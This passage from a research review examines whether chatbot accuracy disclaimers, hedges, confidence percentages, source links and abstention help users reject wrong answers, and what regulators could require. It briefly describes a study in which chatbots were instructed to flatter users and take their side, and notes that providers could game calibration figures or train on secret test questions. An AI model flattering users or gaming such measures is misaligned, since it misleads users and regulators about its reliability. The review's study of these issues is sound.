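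With the beans, no aid significantly improved the ratio. When the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they adopted it almost completely, the disclaimer raised the rejection of bad advice from 68% to 79%, but the share following good advice fell from 47% to 39%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the pattern looks more like general distrust than better judgement.

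The disclaimer told participants to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The experiment therefore tested whether a disclaimer makes people believe advice less readily, but not whether they would have looked anything up, as most real notices ask them to do.

### Trials that found little or no effect

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for whichever diagnosis they had not chosen. Students changed their answers 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one.

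The title overstates the results. The students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. The data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial could not show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

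*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in all. Participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone, and then rated their agreement with statements on the subject. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer below the article made no significant difference to their views or their trust in AI. A much longer passage, shown before the article, explained that AI systems can reflect human biases and make things up. It lowered trust in AI, but the article influenced readers about as much as it did without the passage.

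In the second experiment, some participants read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarized the main criticisms of the theory. This did reduce the article's influence, and adding the longer warning beforehand reduced it further. People apparently needed a reason to doubt these particular arguments. But an economic theory is a matter of opinion as well as fact, so the result may not apply to factual errors such as a wrong date or drug dose.

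*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on flattery, in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Participants trusted the chatbot slightly less if a banner warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

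Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. This may well be correct, but the contrast in their data is less sharp than the title suggests. The banner lowered the measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Its estimated effect on how right people felt was 0.08, but the margin of error allowed for a reduction of up to 0.19, so a small effect on influence is still possible. The researchers leave open whether warnings about factual errors have the same limits.

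### The June 2026 review

A notice may be least effective on a company's own chatbot, because customers expect an airline or a bank to know its own rules. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews what is known about chatbots that speak for organizations, and distinguishes *skepticism* (realizing that an answer may need checking), *verification* (checking it) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). A notice could make users skeptical and still not protect them, because they might not check the answer, or might check it and miss the error.

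The review's main table lists 18 studies, on subjects including car shopping, medical questions and management consulting. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. As a result, when a warning has no effect, researchers often cannot tell whether people overlooked it, ignored it or looked for the error without finding it. Few of the studies involved an organization's own chatbot, so the reviewers mostly had to draw on similar situations.

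Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of those they reviewed. They expect better results from making the riskier parts of an answer visible and easy to check. They also see promise in describing where a system tends to fail, though the evidence is limited.

The review's verdict on warnings depends on only three of the 18 studies, those by Bo, Kıyak, Spearing and their colleagues, because the others did not test a general warning. The review does not cite Nahar and colleagues' experiment, which would have made the evidence look somewhat better, though still mixed.

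### Why notices lose force

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics by chatbots, cites *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), research on computer security warnings by Anderson, Vance and colleagues. Bo and colleagues likewise expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade with long use. Ignoring the disclaimer is partly reasonable if most checks find nothing wrong. These trials did not follow people for weeks, so it is unknown how quickly the effect fades with chatbots.

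The placement of a warning also matters. Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down its warnings that AI-generated medical advice may be wrong. A reader who sees a warning only after the advice may already have made up their mind. But moving the warning may not be enough, since the medical students ignored a prominent one.

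*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared small, bold and top-of-page disclaimers in a survey of 52 people and found no significant difference in how much participants said the disclaimer had influenced them. This exploratory study by a school student is weak evidence. Participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, almost as high as the others did, so the question clearly did not measure the disclaimer's influence. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in what it said.

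The usual wording is also too vague to tell users which answers to check. More specific messages can work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. But the banner about flattery had little effect even though it named the exact problem.

Finally, a specific answer can outweigh the general notice below it. Suppose a chatbot tells a homeowner that "section 4 of your policy covers flood damage up to €50,000". The answer is precise and sounds as if it comes from the policy. The notice is about chatbots in general and gives the homeowner no reason to doubt section 4. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence without improving their judgement, which suggests that people will usually trust the answer despite the notice.

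### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws, including ones in New York and California, require certain chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. People who form attachments to chatbots already know that chatbots are not human, they point out, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them. Reminding a lonely user that their only source of support is a machine could deepen that loneliness, and in extreme cases might encourage suicidal thoughts.

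There is good evidence that reminders tell people little they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of participants who saw no label knew they had been talking to an AI. In the experiment on flattery, a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on when reminders help and when they hurt.

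This argument does not count against accuracy notices, because it concerns identity disclosure, where the feared harm comes from disturbing an emotional bond. A warning that a chatbot may have the wrong drug dose does not disturb that bond in the same way, and it gives people a practical reason to ask a pharmacist.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers from answers

A model can also include a warning in the answer itself, where it is harder to miss. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often 17 language models did this when asked 500 common medical questions, three times each, between February and April 2025. Models released in 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of answers, compared with 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

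The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. The researchers used the models through the developers' programming interfaces, which do not show the notices that appear in the ordinary apps. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise. They did not count "Ask your doctor", although it may be more useful. Disclaimers were rarest, at 2.5% across all years, on questions about medicine safety, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets.

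For questions about medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like a mistake. Their own figures for the four models from that year average about 10%, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in 27% of its answers about mammograms and 69% of those about chest X-rays. The decline is real, but for images it was probably much smaller than they report.

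It is unclear why the disclaimers disappeared. Models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought them less necessary. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests a commercial motive, since people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more when there are no disclaimers. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

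A newer study of mental health answers, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,055 answers from 41 models and found an AI or medical disclaimer in 11% of them. This does not show that disclaimers have returned since 2025, because the study used a broader definition and mental health was one of the subjects on which earlier models included disclaimers most often. Rates also varied widely between models, with 21 below 2% and one at 91%. Meanwhile, 85% of the answers advised seeing a professional, so many models still send people to someone better qualified even though they have stopped describing their own limits.

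### The case for notices all the same

A notice is very easy to add, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. There is also little sign that notices do harm. Nahar and colleagues found that a warning did not lower people's ratings of genuine answers, and Bo and colleagues found no significant drop in people's use of correct advice when it came with a disclaimer.

The trials may also underestimate how much notices affect new users. Many participants, including those in the no-warning groups, must have seen ChatGPT's notice before they took part. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one. These comparisons measure the effect of one more reminder, not of learning for the first time that a fluent answer can be invented. Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may work best for newcomers and occasional users.

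A notice also creates a record of what the provider told its users, which can count for or against the provider in a legal dispute.

A general warning may lead providers or regulators to assume that users are protected when they are not. Providers are well placed to test this by showing different warnings to randomly chosen users and comparing how often each group opens the sources. Using questions with known correct answers would let them distinguish extra checking of wrong answers from extra checking of all answers.

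## Can a system show users which answers to doubt?

A general notice is the same whether a model gives Einstein's birthday, which it reliably gets right, or Adam Kalai's, which it makes up. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), general messages about risk lowered people's trust in AI health information but didn't change how confident they were in their decisions to rely on it. An *answer-level signal* can differ from one answer to the next. It may be a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a percentage, a link to a source, or a display showing that the model gave several different answers to the same question. A system can also decline to answer.

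A signal helps users decide which answers to doubt only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and users act on it. DeepSeek's warning on medical and legal answers is not designed to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### How much checking a flag can save

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. It flags 25 as doubtful, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are right. Checking an answer takes three minutes and always reveals any error.

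| What the user checks | Time | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 0 | 20 |
| 25 answers at random | 75 minutes | 5 on average | 15 |
| The 25 flagged answers | 75 minutes | 15 | 5 |
| All 100 answers | 300 minutes | 20 | 0 |

A user who checks only the flagged answers finds three-quarters of the errors in a quarter of the time. Finding the other five errors would mean checking the 75 unflagged answers, which would take another 225 minutes, or 45 minutes per error. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film titles. One in 15 of the unflagged answers is wrong, so the user has reason to trust them more than the flagged ones, but not to treat them as verified.

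Flags become easier to ignore as models improve, because more of them are false alarms. If only 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system still flags three-quarters of the wrong answers and one-eighth of the right ones, it will flag 15 wrong answers and about 123 right ones. Checking the flagged answers would still find most of the errors, but nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

### Doubt expressed in words

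A model can learn to hedge during post-training, or a separate program can add hedges afterwards. Yeh and colleagues' program estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. A language model then rewrites the answer with a phrase that matches the corrected figure. For example, if answers that sound 95% certain are right only 60% of the time, the program might add "probably". The program improved calibration by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for the correction. However, language models rather than people judged how confident each phrase sounded.

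People respond strongly to phrases that express certainty or doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure", 68% with "I'm fairly sure" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase was judged only about 25 times.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges improve decisions. In the experiment, 404 American crowdworkers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure,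 but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

People who saw plain answers agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. General hedges had a weaker effect (77.6% and 67.9%) that was not statistically significant. The people without AI answers did best, at 74.2%. An exploratory analysis shows where the differences arose:

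| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person group: unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| General group: hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| General group: unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |

A first-person hedge helped people reject wrong answers and did little harm when the answer was right. People who saw hedges on some answers also rejected more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. The hedges apparently made them warier of every answer, so one would expect a good general warning to provide part of the same benefit. They still accepted almost half of the wrong answers that carried a hedge.

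The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the experiment measured how people react to hedges, not how well a system can choose which answers to hedge. Caution also helps more with a search engine that is wrong half the time than it would with a more accurate one. And participants may behave differently when the symptoms are their own.

### Confidence as a percentage

A developer can estimate how likely an answer is to be right by calculating a percentage from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, asking the model to state a percentage with its answer, or asking it afterwards how likely the answer is to be true. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the last two methods on 99 trivia questions. The percentages the models stated with their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones very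 well, with an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. But these figures depend on only nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet.

When researchers asked DeepSeek how confident it was in answers it had already given, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. Rewording that question moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold, even though the answers themselves stayed the same. A system that flagged every answer below 80% would therefore flag different answers depending on how its developer worded the question.

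Meyer and colleagues caution that a stated percentage may be learned rhetoric and may not reflect the model's internal uncertainty. They did not test this, but two other experiments from 2026 give some reason to worry.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly available models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were in it. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. A pure estimate of whether the answer is right should not depend on who gave it. A simple remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence. This improved calibration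 but did not remove the larger problem. Post-training had raised the models' average calibration error by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) found stated confidence even less informative. Four small models solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Their average confidence at the first mistake was still between 95.3% and 99.9%. The models did respond to low confidence when Theron inserted it: they corrected themselves 4 to 23 percentage points more often when the figure at that step was changed to 10% than when it was 95%. But inserting 10% after a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning and reduced the share of problems solved by up to 23 points.

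These results may be compatible with the good trivia scores, because Theron's models are much smaller than Claude Sonnet 5, one of them supplied only 66 of the 2,017 errors, and spotting a faulty step in a proof is a different task from knowing whether one remembers a name. But the results show that a developer cannot assume a percentage that works for trivia will work elsewhere.

Users may also misunderstand an accurate percentage. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence displays. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked.

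In the same study, 5,151 Americans each rated a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Answers marked as high-confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, against 3.62 for low-confidence ones. The difference was small, given that in one version the stated confidence dropped from 85% to 30%. Participants trusted percentages slightly less than the labels "high" and "low", although Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust a precise number too much. Since participants only rated a screenshot, the experiment does not show how they would act on a number.

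When a perfectly calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, one in five is wrong, but the score doesn't show which. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but, for this reason, didn't improve their decisions.

Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily help people judge answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, while the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word. Participants' accuracy was 66% without the display and between 62% and 65% with it, not a significant difference. Marking individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.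 Marking the reasoning steps reduced the share of questions on which people opened a link from 56% to 32%, perhaps because they took the display itself as a check on the answer. Each group had only 48 people, and each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Links to sources

A system can search for documents and write its answer from them, or write the answer first and then look for pages that support it. Either way, a link can lead to a page that does not support the claim, as the European broadcasters often found. Unlike a percentage, a link lets users check the answer, but only if they open it.

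In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Overall accuracy, in the last column, averages the results for Theta's right and wrong answers.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
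|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Chatbots normally give explanations without being asked, so the bottom row is closest to ordinary use.

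Nobody did much better than a coin toss, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones, and the results may differ on easier questions. The test also favored links, because all its sources were real and relevant, which isn't always true in real products.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people opened one for a wrong answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they did not. Opening the source may not explain the whole difference, since people who click may simply be more careful. Even when they opened a source, people accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. If users in the flagging example checked no better than this, they would catch only five or six of the 15 flagged errors.

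People seem to find it hard to check an answer against its source, even when the source is one click away. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), only one of 21 people noticed a statement that contradicted the assistant's own source. The main experiment, with 180 people, found that an assistant's friendly behaviour can make this worse. When the assistant first asked about their preferences, people were more satisfied and accepted more answers unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement they had been given.

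### Disagreement between repeated answers

Guesses tend to vary, so a system can generate several answers to the same question and show the user whether they agree. This doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, but each extra answer takes computing time.

The main weakness of comparing repeated answers is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Meyer and colleagues collected three more answers to each trivia question. Agreement between answers predicted correctness much less well than the stated percentage did, with an AUC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. In six of the 17 errors, all three extra answers repeated the mistake, so a user who saw four identical answers would have been wrongly reassured.

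Some evidence suggests that people respond to visible contradictions. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One had more than two-thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with those three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations, so most people still missed or ignored the contradiction. The three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways, and the experiment did not show people repeated answers side by side.

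### Declining to answer

Abstention is the strongest signal, because it leaves the user no answer to rely on. A system can abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold or when its repeated answers disagree, but its abstentions are then only as reliable as the measure it uses. If the system in the flagging example withheld all 25 doubtful answers, it would prevent 15 errors without any effort from the user. It would also withhold 10 right answers, and five errors would still reach the user.

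The 2024 experiment allows a rough estimate of when this trade is worthwhile. Compared with people who saw plain answers, people without AI answers were 31.7 percentage points more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong and 10.6 points less accurate on those it got right. If q is the chance that an answer is wrong, withholding it helps when

31.7 × q > 10.6 × (1 − q)

which means when q is above about 25%. The alternative could also be an answer with a first-person hedge. Withholding then gains 12.7 points on wrong answers and loses 11.3 on right ones, so it pays only when q is above about 47%. By this estimate, a system should hedge when it has a moderate chance of being wrong and abstain when it is about as likely to be wrong as right.

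This assumes that someone who reads "I don't know" will behave like the people who never saw an AI answer, nearly all of whom searched the web. Someone who gives up or asks a chatbot that guesses more readily will gain less.

### What a regulator could require

The mildest rule would make providers publish how often their systems decline to answer, how often the answers they give are wrong, and how closely any confidence the systems display matches their accuracy. Artificial Analysis already publishes some of these figures, so the idea is practical.

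Providers could game any one of these figures, for example by abstaining too often or giving every answer the same confidence. A regulator would therefore need several figures, including one that measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It would also have to keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

Calibration tests also depend on accurate marking. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, automatic marking counted seven correct answers as wrong, which made both models look less accurate and more overconfident than they were. Results for one subject may not apply to another, so a good score on trivia would not justify displaying "95%" beside a drug dose. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone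 has validated it for the specific task and setting.

A stricter rule could set a minimum standard for medical or legal answers, for example that no more than 5% of a system's unflagged answers may be wrong. The system in the flagging example would fail, since 5 of its 75 unflagged answers (6.7%) are wrong. It could pass by flagging all 100 answers, but then the flags wouldn't show users which answers to doubt, so the rule would also have to limit how many right answers a system may flag or withhold. Doctors and lawyers would have to write the test questions and keep them up to date, which would be expensive. Some providers might block health questions altogether, including those their systems answer well.

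A third possibility is to let providers design the signal but require user tests showing that it works. Kim and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiment at Microsoft, favour testing and advise regulators against blanket requirements on how systems express uncertainty until there is more research. Microsoft has an interest in flexible rules, but the advice fits the evidence. A rule requiring uncertainty displays could have led a provider to adopt the display that made people open fewer links. Providers should have to show that their signal leads people to reject more wrong answers while still using nearly as many right ones. Ratings of trust or satisfaction would not be enough evidence of this.

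Such tests need not cost much. In the 2024 experiment, researchers paid 656 people $5 each, or about $3,300, including those whose responses they later excluded. In the 2025 experiment, they paid 320 people $3.75 each, or $1,200. Staff time and fees would add to this, and a provider would have to repeat the test after major changes to its model, but a large company could easily afford it. The regulator should choose the questions and the wrong answers, because a provider could otherwise pick errors that anyone would spot.

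Many users prefer a system that sounds sure, and this is the hardest objection to answer. In the 2024 experiment, people's willingness to use the search engine averaged 3.25 out of 5 with plain answers, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with general hedges. A provider that can choose its wording therefore has a commercial reason to use general hedges, although they did less to prevent mistakes than first-person ones.

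People say they want to know when a chatbot is uncertain. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice and 77% about legal matters, but only 42% about role-play and games. In their experiment, trust fell furthest when an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong, but participants learned of the mistake only because the researchers told them. In ordinary use, a provider whose chatbot admits uncertainty may lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot sounds more confident and whose errors go unnoticed. A rule that applied to both providers would reduce that disadvantage.
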